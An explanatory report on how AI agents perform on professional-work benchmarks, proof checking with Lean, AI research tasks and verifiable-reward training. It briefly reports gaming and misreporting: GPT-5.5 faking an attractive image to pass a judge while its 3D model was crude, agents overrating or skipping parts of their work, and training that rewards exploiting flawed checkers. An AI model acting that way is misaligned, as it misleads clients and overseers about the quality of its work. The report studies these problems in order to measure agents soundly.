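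Most of the projects came through the freelance platform Upwork, where the team recruited 358 people and paid them an average of $41 per project for samples of past work. The team then filtered out many types of project:

| Excluded work | Example | Effect on the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Needs contact with the client | Tutoring | Agents never have to ask questions or respond to comments |
| Needs a team | Project management | Agents never have to coordinate with others |
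| Takes time to show results | Search engine optimization | Graders can judge everything at once |
| Can't be displayed in a web browser | Desktop applications | Some software work is missing |
| AI could already do much of it | Content writing | Scores are lower than they would be across all freelance work |

The first three exclusions remove some of the messiness of ordinary freelancing. The remaining tasks have fairly complete briefs, and a person has to judge the quality of the work. An agent can inspect its own files repeatedly, but it never hears from the client.

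Three people compare the agent's work on each project with the professional's, and the majority decides whether it passes. To pass, the agent's work must be acceptable to a reasonable client and satisfy the brief at least as well as the professional's did. The agent may leave out minor things that the professional also left out. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics, but found that work could meet every criterion and still fall below professional standards, especially in design. So they switched to a single overall judgement, which catches faults that nobody thought to list but gives no credit for progress. An animation with one unacceptable scene gets the same result as an empty file. To track progress below the pass mark, the team also had graders compare two agents' work and say which was closer to acceptable.

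### The rise from 2.5% to 41.3%

When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, completed six of the 240 projects (2.5%). The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported much higher rates in July 2026, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported still higher ones.

| Results from | Agent's model | Automation rate | Approximate number of projects |
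|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | About 21% | 50 |
| | Claude Opus 5.5 | About 21% | 50 |
| | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

With 240 projects, the margin of error on Fable 5.2's rate is about 6 points, so the rise since 2025 and its lead over the other two November models are both unlikely to be due to chance.

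Some of the rise came from giving agents more time, tools and money. The 2025 agents spent an average of $2.34 per project, and the standard computer-use set-up stopped after an hour. By July 2026 agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, a graphics processor when they needed one, and a budget of $50 per project. Fable 5 had $150 because it costs more per token. The models also improved. Fable 5 did almost twice as well as Opus 4.8 in the same scaffold, although its larger budget complicates the comparison.

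The July set-up also included a second agent as a critic. It opened the files, took screenshots and checked the work against the brief, as a demanding client might. The first agent then revised its work until the critic approved it or the budget ran out. The Center added the critic because agents tended to overrate their own work. It says the critic improved the results and helped agents make use of larger budgets, but it gives no figures for the same agents without a critic.

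Such a critic substitutes for the client's feedback, and it may help more than an instruction to be careful. In the 2025 study, the team told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to check its outputs with screenshots and look for errors. It completed 2.1% of the projects, the same share as Grok 4, which had no such instruction. The two models differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that the instruction made little difference.

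### How far to trust the graders

Mazeika and colleagues report that graders agreed 94.4% of the time on whether work was acceptable. Almost everything failed at the time, so agreement would have been high even by chance. Two graders who each accepted a random 3% of projects would agree about 94.2% of the time. The figure mainly shows that graders agreed that most of the work was bad, not that they could agree on which projects were good.

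The team's other checks are more informative. Team members reviewed all the work that graders had accepted, so the 2.5% figure is unlikely to be too high. Two of them also regraded a random sample of 50 comparisons and found no work that graders had wrongly rejected. A sample of that size can't rule out an error rate of up to 5.8%, but even that rate would have put the best agent at only about 8%.

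Graders agreed less when they compared two agents' work. They could prefer either agent's work or call a tie, and two graders gave the same answer 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. They picked opposite winners only 5.9% of the time. In the other disagreements, one grader picked a winner and the other called a tie.

The best agent now passes about 41% of projects. Two graders who passed projects at random at that rate would agree only about half the time, so a high agreement rate would be much stronger evidence of reliable grading than before. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the work improved. Early failures were often obvious, and graders spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each project and were told to stop once they found a critical flaw. Subtle flaws take longer to find, and a grader who runs out of time may miss one, which would make newer agents look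 better than they are.

The index also doesn't measure how often graders would accept a second professional's work. The original freelancer's version defines success, so people in effect score 100%. METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches that their projects had already merged. If graders accepted a second freelancer's work at that same rate, Fable 5.2's 41.3% would be about 61% of the human rate.

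### An automated judge that was too lenient

Since human grading is slow and expensive, the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opened both versions in professional software and decided whether a client would accept the agent's version. The Center used results from four earlier models to set the judge's threshold so that its overall pass rate matched the human graders'. It then tried the judge on two newer models.

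| Model | Human graders | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models combined | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models in nearly the same order as the human graders did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. It is therefore useful for tracking relative progress but not for estimating how much work agents can do.

An AI judge is less predictable than a test suite, and its errors depend on what it can see. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model it built was crude and untextured. A judge could detect this only by opening the model and comparing it with the picture, which requires skill with the same software the agent had used poorly.

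This also limits what a critic agent can do. If the critic judges only the picture, an agent can satisfy it without fixing the model, and more rounds of criticism will not help. The Center also cites GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, where an automated grader agreed with human experts about 5 percentage points less often than the experts agreed with one another.

### Long professional tasks graded by programs

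In *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) set out to test agents on realistic work without the cost of human graders. They gathered 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, including finance, medicine, engineering and visual media. Many are based on past projects that took experts days or weeks. Agents receive the instructions and input files, but the correct result stays hidden until grading.

Every task needs something that a program can measure. Sun and colleagues would accept a request to recreate an existing game, since a program can compare the maps, characters and events with the original, but they would reject "Design an RPG game with monsters" because it has no objective target. When a program can't read the result directly, as with some videos, an AI model answers narrow yes-or-no questions about it, and code turns the answers into a score.

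Most tasks have a minimum requirement and a quality score. For example, an agent that writes instructions for a milling machine scores zero if the cutting tool collides with anything, even if the part is otherwise accurate. If there is no collision, the score depends on how closely the finished surface matches the design. An agent passes the task only with full marks.

In June 2026 the best agent, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, passed 24.0% of the public tasks. The benchmark has three overlapping levels, and the results show how much partial credit changes the picture:

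| Level | Tasks | Passed | Average score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term | 67 | 38.1% | 64.7% |
| Full-Spectrum | 55 | 22.7% | 36.0% |
| Last-Exam | 38 | 0% | 11.2% |

No agent passed more than one task at the hardest level. Sun and colleagues chose those tasks because agents did badly on them, so the results show how much agents can still improve, not how they perform on typical work.

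Scores have since risen. Snorkel AI, which helps fund the benchmark, ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first in November 2026 on its leaderboard, *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*. The model passed 45.9% of 122 tasks, with an average score of 77.4%. Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 each passed 43.4%, and GPT-6 Astra passed 42.6%. Some of the rise comes from the new set of tasks. GPT-6 Astra passed 34.2% of the previous set, according to Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*.

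Agents still fail more than half of these tasks even though grading is automatic, so human grading can't be the only reason for low scores on professional work. But the automatic grading doesn't give agents feedback while they work, because they can't see the correct result or their score.

On MirrorCode, by contrast, agents can check their work against the original program. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56% of MirrorCode tasks, compared with 20.4% on Agents' Last Exam with the model's best scaffold. This gap is consistent with runtime feedback helping agents, but MirrorCode also has larger budgets and consists entirely of software tasks, which agents are generally good at.

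### Length does not explain the freelance results

The Remote Labor Index provides more direct evidence on whether long projects are harder for agents. The Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long the professional had taken and found that agents' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer.

METR's time-horizon formula doesn't fit these projects. Agents still couldn't do some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game. They took minutes to finish other work that would take a person hours, including some digital art and coding.

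The pattern rests on few successes per model, from 15 for GPT-5.5 to 38 for Fable 5, and it could change as models improve. The freelancers reported their own times, and errors in those reports would make any real decline look smaller. Still, a project's length seems to matter much less here than the kind of work. The excess success rate, which corrects for human time, would therefore be of little use on these projects.

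### The same models under human and automatic grading

Several models were tested on both benchmarks. They ran in the same basic scaffolds for the July results on the Remote Labor Index and the results below on Agents' Last Exam, with Codex for OpenAI's models and Claude Code for Anthropic's. The table uses the first version of Agents' Last Exam so that the results in the table's last column cover nearly the same tasks.

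| Model | Remote Labor Index, graded by people | Agents' Last Exam, graded by programs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 24.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 15.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 22.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | About 21% | 34.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | About 21% | 38.2% |

Every model did worse on the work that people graded. In the July tests, this was true even though agents had up to 24 hours and a critic on the freelance projects, compared with five hours and no critic on Agents' Last Exam.

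The gap can't be attributed to the graders alone, because the tasks differ in subject and in how precisely they define success. The freelance projects include a lot of design, video and 3D work, while Agents' Last Exam has more finance, science and computing. Even with the same grading method, scores vary widely by subject. On Agents' Last Exam, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 averaged roughly 55 to 85% in computational mathematics and in agriculture and the environment, but below 25% in education. GPT-5.5 scored higher than Fable 5 on that benchmark but completed less than half as many freelance projects, so the two benchmarks measure partly different skills.

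The comparison would be fairer if professionals reviewed the work that passed the automatic checks on Agents' Last Exam. If they rejected half of it, as METR's maintainers did with code, the pass rates would fall close to those on the freelance projects.

The scoring rule can matter as much as the choice of grader. GPT-6 Astra's results on the three benchmarks show this:

| Benchmark | Grader | Fully acceptable work | Partial credit |
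|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Automation Reports, October 2026 | People | None of 11 tasks | 65% |
| Remote Labor Index | People | About 21% | Not used |
| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | Programs | 42.6% | 73.1% |

The Epoch and Agents' Last Exam results are 8 points apart with partial credit, but more than 40 points apart when only fully acceptable work counts. The strict measure is more useful to a company that wants to hand over a whole job. If a company's staff will finish the work, partial credit is more useful, provided that they can find and fix the faults in less time than it would take to start again.

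### Broken files, unfamiliar software and missing knowledge

Many early failures on freelance projects had little to do with taste. Mazeika and colleagues analysed roughly 400 evaluations and recorded the problems in each piece of work, which could have more than one:

| Problem | Share of work affected | Could the agent have checked? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted files | 17.6% | Yes, by trying to open them |
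| Incomplete work | 35.7% | Usually, by comparing it with the brief |
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Only with good judgement |
| Inconsistencies between files | 14.8% | Often, by viewing the files side by side |

One agent delivered an eight-second video when the brief asked for eight minutes. A program could have rejected that as easily as a client did. The 2.5% result therefore reflects basic errors as well as the difficulty of satisfying a human judge, and agents could have raised it considerably by avoiding those errors, even without better taste.

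Other checks were possible in principle, but the agents couldn't do them. Mazeika and colleagues found that agents often could not verify and correct their work when that meant looking, listening or interacting, as in architecture, games and websites. An agent that can't play a new game, for example, gets no feedback about broken controls that a person could notice in a few minutes of play. The runtime feedback a task provides therefore depends partly on the agent, and agents will be able to check more of their work as they get better at using graphical software.

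The tools may also have lowered scores on Agents' Last Exam. Graphical software is the main tool for 34% of its public tasks, but agents usually tried to do the work with scripts. But this does not seem to be the main cause of failure, because GPT-5.5 in Codex passed 23.3% of the 105 tasks that an agent can attempt without a graphical desktop, about the same as on the full set.

Sun and colleagues think that missing professional knowledge matters more. They sorted the failures of Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code by cause, and about three-quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. An agent that doesn't know how a specialist would do the job may carry out the wrong method perfectly, like the agents that used the wrong black-hole formulas in TheoPhysEval. A client or colleague might notice the mistake in an early draft, but agents in all three benchmarks get no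 comments on their drafts.

The scaffold, the software around the model, can also distort a model's results. GPT-5.4 passed 7.2% of the tasks in Codex and 20.5% in another scaffold, OpenClaw. Differences this large are unusual. Sun and colleagues found that, among well-built scaffolds, changing the model affected results about three times as much as changing the scaffold. But someone who saw only the Codex result could have attributed the failures to the difficulty of professional work, when they came largely from the scaffold.

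## Mathematics with a proof checker, and AI research without one

A computer can check whether a mathematical proof is valid. VentureBeat reported in *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) that AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The hypothesis, which concerns prime numbers, had been open for 167 years. Research on AI itself has no comparable check. Its experiments can be expensive and their results noisy, and someone has to decide which ones are worth running.

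### What the proof checker Lean does

Lean is a formal language for writing mathematics and a program that checks it. An agent states a theorem in Lean and writes a proof, in which every step must follow from a definition, an earlier result or a rule of logic. If a step doesn't follow, Lean reports an error there and shows what still needs proof.

Suppose an agent is proving that the sum of two even numbers is even. It writes the numbers as 2m and 2n and states that their sum is 2(m + n), which Lean can confirm. If it had written 2mn, Lean would reject that line, and the agent could correct it and check again. The agent can also mark part of a long proof as unfinished and check that the rest would work if that part were true. This lets it split a hard theorem into smaller results, called lemmas, and work on them one at a time, much as an agent rebuilding a program can fix one failing test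 after another.

Lean checks each proof step exactly, but its feedback is limited. When Lean rejects a step, the error doesn't show whether the step is false or only needs a more detailed argument. It would also accept proofs of a hundred true lemmas that bring an agent no closer to the theorem. And if someone defines "even" wrongly, Lean may accept a valid proof about the wrong numbers. People still have to read the theorem's statement and definitions, although these are usually much shorter than the proof.

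### The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture

Quantum computers can factor large numbers far faster than any known method for ordinary computers, because the problem contains a hidden repeating pattern. The computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis asked whether an exponential speed-up was also possible for an input without such a pattern, like a random string of 0s and 1s. They showed that it was not, at least for yes-or-no questions, if a certain statement about polynomials was true. That statement remained unresolved from 2008 until 2026.

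PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), from the startup Physical Superintelligence, illustrates it with this polynomial, in which each x is a bit that equals 0 or 1:

f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

A bit's influence is the change in f when the bit flips, squared and averaged over all inputs. Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. The influence of x₃ is 0.01. Flipping x₁ changes f by 0.2, but only when x₂ is 1, so its influence is 0.02, and the same goes for x₂.

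The conjecture says that if a polynomial's values stay between 0 and 1, its influence can't be spread so thinly that no single bit matters, however many bits there are. Some bit must have an influence of at least a fixed power of v/d, where v is the variance of the polynomial's value and d is its degree (the largest number of bits multiplied together). According to Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, PSI's system proved that for a fixed variance the largest influence is at least about 1/d⁶.

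The theorem gives an ordinary computer a way to simulate a quantum one. If a quantum computer reads its input T times, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial of degree at most 2T. The ordinary computer can read the most influential bit, put its value into the polynomial, and repeat until the remaining bits barely affect the result. The theorem guarantees that an influential bit exists until then. The number of reads therefore grows as a power of T instead of exponentially, and the simulation works for most random inputs. The result doesn't affect factoring, where the input has a pattern.

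### Whether Lean guided the search

PSI's system ran instances of a non-public Anthropic model and completed a proof on the third day of the run. Lean accepted it. PSI then gave the system related problems, and while working on them it improved the result twice. Lean also accepted the final version. Four researchers who had proved a special case in August studied the proof and wrote an explanation of it for other experts.

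Lean therefore certified the result, but it is unclear whether the system also used Lean to find the proof. It may have tested lemmas in Lean along the way, or it may have worked in ordinary mathematical prose and translated the proof at the end. A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026), says the system checked its intermediate reasoning but doesn't explain how. Aaronson didn't know how much of the success was due to PSI's scaffold and how much to the model.

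If Lean guided the search, the system had excellent runtime feedback for three days. If Lean only certified the proof, the model found the proof by judging its own reasoning, as agents did on the unpublished physics calculations. The case would then be evidence for nearly the opposite conclusion, that a strong model can manage a long piece of work without outside feedback.

Another project did use Lean throughout. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 478*, describes how the AI safety startup Resolution had agents translate the proof of a known theorem in geometry into Lean. A researcher and some agents first wrote a 112-page plan that divided the proof into small steps and closely followed the published literature. One agent then coordinated others that worked out the mathematics, wrote the Lean code and checked that the project was on track. The project took about a week and an estimated $135,000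 of computation, and produced about 600,000 lines of Lean. The task resembled rebuilding a large program, because the plan fixed the goal, each piece had an exact check, and the agents didn't have to discover a new proof.

### What people had to check before

Without such a check, errors in a proof can go unnoticed. Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein released a proof of the conjecture in 2019, then retracted it after a colleague found what looked like a fatal flaw in one lemma, according to an update to Aaronson's post *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*. They could not have completed a Lean version without repairing that lemma.

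A year before PSI's result, Aaronson did the checking himself. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), he describes telling GPT-5 why its argument about quantum computing was wrong, after which the model tried again and improved it, for a few rounds. The model could use the feedback, but each round needed an expert who could find the mistake.

OpenAI's release of 372 mathematical results in October 2026 offers a partial test of how well a model does when not everything goes through Lean. Aaronson noted the next day in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that some of the results had Lean certificates and others did not, and that people had understood almost none of the proofs so far. That same day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument and work that depended on it, and revised fourteen others (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*,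 2026). Lean would reject an argument that a sign error had broken, so the faulty argument presumably had no complete Lean proof. Three withdrawals is a small number for a release of this size, which suggests that the model could often write correct proofs in prose, although a count made after one day can't include errors that took readers longer to find.

The release also included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimization problems. This proof did have a Lean certificate. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, found that the proof used a completely new construction. But she also found the paper so badly written that she couldn't read it without AI help, and its citations were often irrelevant. The model did superbly on the proof, which Lean can check, and poorly on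 the writing, which only a reader can judge. This fits the feedback explanation unusually well because both are parts of the same work. However, the poor writing may only mean that OpenAI put little effort into making the papers readable.

### Why AI research is harder to check

Some AI research does have quick, exact checks. In his Redwood Research post, Greenblatt gives the example of writing a fast version of a model design from a precise specification. An agent can run the fast version and a slow, trusted one on the same small inputs and compare the outputs. It can also test whether a new prompt or scaffold raises a model's score on a quick benchmark.

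In full-scale training, a change that makes a run faster may also make the resulting model slightly worse, and the only way to find out may be to train a large model. Greenblatt thinks that most machine-learning research at AI companies either needs expensive tests like that or takes judgement, for example to come up with ideas or interpret results.

Noise makes the feedback even less useful. Suppose a new training method raises a model's average benchmark score by 1 point, but scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point. If a researcher trains one model with each method, the better method will score lower about 24% of the time. Averaging eight runs of each method reduces that to about 2%. If each run costs $10,000, answering this one question more reliably costs $160,000. Lean gives the same result every time it checks a given proof, at very little cost.

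### How often OpenAI's agents finish research tasks

OpenAI estimated how often its agents complete research tasks without human help in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which it published in November. The main figures appear in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026):

| Type of task | Period | Completed without help |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | March | 23% |
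| | October | 46% |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | March | 13% |
| | October | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 1 August to 18 October | 79% |
| Writing code that runs and serves models | 1 August to 18 October | 25% |

OpenAI described how it judges success in a September report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026). An AI agent classified tasks as successes or failures when it could find the actual outcome, and OpenAI left out uncertain cases. OpenAI updated this method for the November comparison, so the details may differ.

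Leaving out uncertain cases could overstate agents' success rate, because outcomes are probably hardest to establish for open-ended work. For example, if agents completed 50% of 80 tasks with a clear outcome and 20% of 20 tasks without one, the reported rate would be 50% and the true rate 44%. OpenAI also warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents. If researchers stop assigning the kind of work agents tend to fail at, the success rate will rise even if the agents stay the same.

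The September report adds that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months needed at least one human intervention. In those tasks, a researcher supplied some of the feedback that a test suite or proof checker might supply elsewhere.

### Whether feedback explains the ranking

In October, success fell from 46% to 35% on tasks that took humans roughly twice as long, close to the 32% that METR's average slope would predict. On that slope, a drop from 79% to 25% would correspond to tasks about 16 times as long. Serving tasks may well take longer than monitoring tasks, but task length seems unlikely to explain the whole drop.

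Feedback doesn't explain the ranking in any simple way either. Agents had a lower success rate on the serving tasks than on monitoring training runs, even though the serving tasks offer clearer feedback. An agent writing code to serve a model can run it, compare its output with that of a slower version and measure its speed. An agent monitoring a training run may get no signal if it overlooks a subtle problem.

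The order may have several other causes. Code that serves models often runs on many machines, and some faults appear only under heavy use, so a quick test may miss them. Greenblatt expects step-by-step repair to work less well for such software. Monitoring mostly requires an agent to recognize a problem, not build anything, and it can be easy to get right by default. If nothing went wrong in 70% of training runs, an agent that always reported no problems would be right 70% of the time.

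Other observations in the September report fit the feedback explanation better. OpenAI staff said that agents excelled at troubleshooting the company's research infrastructure, where a repair either gets the experiment running or doesn't. Several teams held office hours to help researchers with such problems, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. High-level planning remained a tiny share of what agents wrote. That could mean that agents plan badly, or that researchers prefer to make those decisions themselves.

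### METR's pilot with two models

Success rates on delegated tasks don't show how much faster a researcher works with a better agent. METR used to measure speed-up by having developers do some tasks without AI, but Becker and colleagues found that many were no longer willing to. In its November pilot, METR instead gave everyone AI and estimated a speed-up of 1.8 times from Claude Opus 4.6 to the newer Claude Fable 5.

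METR assigned the two models to participants at random, so skill and preference didn't affect who used which model, and it counted only active working time. But the figure is provisional because this was a pilot of the method.

The task, making a fine-tuning script run faster, is about as easy to check as any in AI research, and participants didn't have to decide what to improve. Counting only active human time may also understate how much slow feedback delays the work, because a person can do something else while a long job runs. A speed-up of 1.8 on this task is therefore weak evidence about research in which the results take weeks or the question is open.

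METR could test this with the same design by giving one group a script to speed up and another an open research question, with independent researchers grading the answers. If the newer model helped much less on the open question, that would be evidence that progress depends on how easily people and agents can check the work.

A broader assessment has the same weakness, since much of its evidence came from tasks with clear answers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration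 to AI assistance. Outsiders also can't examine most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

### Taste and judgement

Greenblatt argues that poor "taste" and "judgment" hold agents back in research. By these terms he means the ability to make good decisions in cases that aren't straightforward, which he thinks is improving substantially more slowly than agents' general abilities.

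Greenblatt suggests this may be because an agent acquires taste in a field mainly through reinforcement learning on tasks from that field, and this taste doesn't carry over well to others. In fields where such training is difficult, improvement has to come mostly from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. He estimates that pretraining progresses two to three times more slowly than AI as a whole. If he is right, the main cause is a lack of feedback in training, and giving an agent more feedback at runtime would only partly make up for it.

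His evidence comes from trying to automate research on AI safety. At first, Claude Opus 4.5 skipped large parts of its tasks, and this was the main obstacle until he largely fixed it with better prompts and scaffolding. After that, the biggest problem was that agents made rather bad choices or thought something was good when it wasn't. His system could still complete fairly straightforward tasks that would take a person between a day and a few weeks. He often compensated for the agents' poor taste by having them do a project much more thoroughly, which added a lot of low-value work.

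That remedy is practical when the extra work requires few resources, but it would be much less so if every additional experiment involved training a large model. When Greenblatt had agents improve a piece of well-optimized AI research software, they also wasted time waiting for runs to finish. He thought better prompts could fix some of this, and he suspected that poor incentives in training cause some of the behaviour that looks like stupidity. The agents' apparent lack of taste may therefore be partly due to insufficient effort.

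METR's November tests support the claim that agents' judgement is weak. Newsroom America reported that models designed evaluations METR's staff did not find useful, and that they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The second test is more informative here because it requires no experiments or new ideas, so difficulty with those can't explain the failure. But both tests measure how good agents' judgement is now, while Greenblatt's claim is about how fast it is improving. Testing that claim would require giving the same judgement tasks to several generations of models.

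Some evidence points the other way. In OpenAI's November report, researchers criticized the agents' judgement and complained about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to The Rundown AI. One researcher had "no confidence" that people's advantage in ideas would last. These interviews come from one company, and "helped generate" could cover anything from proposing an idea to running the experiment that confirmed it. Still, pretraining research is expensive to test and hard to grade, so on Greenblatt's account, progress there should be slow.

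Weak taste may also matter less than it seems. Greenblatt believes that much current AI progress comes from fairly unexciting work, and that very fast engineers with mediocre taste could speed it up considerably while people supplied the ideas.

### Other reasons for success in mathematics

Mathematics differs from AI research in more than its proof checker, and any of the other differences might explain the results of autumn 2026.

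Models are trained on an enormous amount of mathematics. PSI's proof builds on published ideas from several earlier researchers, and a system trained on all of that literature has an advantage over most people. But the literature on AI is also huge, so training on published work doesn't by itself explain the difference between the two fields. Practice might, because developers can automatically reward correct answers in mathematics much more easily than good research decisions.

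Attempts in mathematics also take little compute compared with training a model. Epoch AI found that AI progress sped up on three of its four measures around the time reasoning models appeared. The exception was WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives a model only five attempts to submit working code. Epoch AI suggests this limit as one possible reason for the exception, which would make sense if newer models gain a lot from repeated attempts.

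Making many attempts is most useful when a checker can identify the correct ones. If an agent has a 1% chance of finding a proof on each independent attempt, five attempts give it about a 5% chance of finding one, and 500 give it more than 99%. But if it can't recognize a correct proof and picks one of its 500 attempts at random, its chance of success is still 1%. Lean removes this problem, at least for attempts that the agent manages to write in Lean.

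The absence of physical experiments in mathematics explains less of its difference from AI research, because most AI research also happens entirely on computers. The obstacles in AI research are the cost of experiments and the wait for results.

Closed problems in theoretical physics help to separate these explanations, since agents solve them without a proof checker:

| | Open conjecture in mathematics | Physics calculation | Research at an AI company |
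|---|---|---|---|
| Large published literature | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cheap attempts | Usually | Usually | Only for small experiments |
| Exact check during the work | Yes, with Lean | No | For some engineering tasks |
| Someone has already chosen the question | Yes | Yes | Often not |

Sous (2026) found in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* that models scored close to the maximum on leading physics benchmarks once experts corrected the faulty questions and answers. Models can therefore succeed on short problems without an exact check, though they may need a well-chosen question. People had identified the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture as important long before any agent worked on it. VentureBeat reported that people still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies across the November results.

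The comparison also favours mathematics because failures there often go unreported. Aaronson was surprised that his conjecture was missing from OpenAI's October release and assumed the company had tried it. If so, the attempt went unreported, whereas OpenAI's 46% figure for research tasks includes failures. A fairer test would give the same model a fixed list of open conjectures, let it use Lean during half of the attempts and only at the end of the others, and publish every result.

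## Training on work that has no automatic check

In training, developers can use proof checkers to reward correct proofs and test suites to reward working code. Agents may therefore do well on easily checked tasks because they have practised similar ones, and not only because they can test their work while they work on a task.

### One round of training

Suppose a developer is training a model to fix bugs. One round of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has four steps:

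1. The model attempts the same bug several times. Its attempts differ because it chooses each word partly at random.
2. A program runs the tests on every attempt and gives a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise.
3. The training software compares each reward with the average for the group.
4. It adjusts the model so that above-average attempts become more likely and below-average ones less likely.

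Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, describe how a common training method, GRPO, makes the comparison in step 3:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If 4 of 16 attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each passing attempt has an advantage of +1.73, and each failing one has −0.58. Training makes attempts like the passing ones more likely, although nobody has shown the model how to fix the bug. If all 16 attempts pass or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the round.

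For a quarterly report, the software can still collect 16 drafts, but it has no tests to run on them. If a person took five minutes to read each draft, one round of drafts for 1,000 reports would take more than 1,300 hours to read.

Most tasks that developers collect from real use have no automatic check. According to *Veritas* (2026), developers can't train on them until someone writes a checker, which is slow and expensive. The checker also has to cover requirements that aren't in the task description. For example, company policy may require an agent to get confirmation before it issues a refund.

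If the checker has a flaw, training rewards attempts that exploit it. Flaws are common even in tests for code. When 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench, they flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject correct solutions. SWE-bench Verified came from the tasks that passed this screening, but it still contained the faulty tests that OpenAI later found.

### Wei's "verifier's law"

In July 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, argued that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei lists five conditions that make training easier. The examples in this table are not Wei's:

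| Condition | Fixing a bug that has good tests | Improving a quarterly report |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees on what a good solution is | Mostly | No, because readers want different things |
| Checking a solution takes seconds | Usually | No, a reader needs minutes |
| Many solutions can go through checking at once | Yes | Only with many readers |
| The check closely tracks quality | If the tests are thorough | Only roughly, because readers disagree |
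| It is easy to rank solutions from worse to better | Yes, by counting the tests they pass | Sometimes |

Preparation can make a task easier to check. An answer key makes it trivial to mark a competition maths problem, and a good set of tests saves someone from reading a program line by line. Other tasks stay hard to check even with preparation. A new diet is easy to propose, but finding out whether it benefits people would take years.

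Wei predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify, and that its abilities will have a "jagged edge" because it will be much smarter at such tasks than at others. As evidence, Wei notes that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed, and that most of these are easy to verify. But Wei also says that benchmarks without the first four properties that make a task easy to verify would struggle to become popular. With few hard-to-verify benchmarks for comparison, the record shows that AI can learn verifiable tasks but gives much less evidence of how slowly it learns others.

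Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, made a similar argument in November 2025, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025). He asks how much an AI can "practice" a task, which requires an environment that the developer can reset, that allows many attempts and that can reward them. A task may meet these conditions in training even if mistakes on the job are irreversible. For instance, a developer can restore a copy of a database after every failed training attempt, but an agent that deletes a customer's only copy can't try again.

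Developers can train on anything that a program can grade. Thomas Kwa therefore concluded in his post for METR that an automatically graded benchmark will overstate real-world performance unless its tasks are more realistic than the AI companies' own training environments, which is hard to achieve.

Training can create a performance gap between kinds of task even if the companies never trained on the benchmark itself. Suppose training a model to fix thousands of tidy bugs raises its success rate from 50% to 80% on new tidy bugs, but only from 50% to 55% on office work. That 25-point gap would appear even if the agent got equally good feedback on both kinds of task while it worked.

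### Replacing the program with a rubric

The main attempt to extend this training to other work uses rubrics. A person or a model writes a list of criteria for each task and gives each one a weight. A second model, the judge, decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that it meets:

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

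Here is an invented rubric for a quarterly report, with two drafts:

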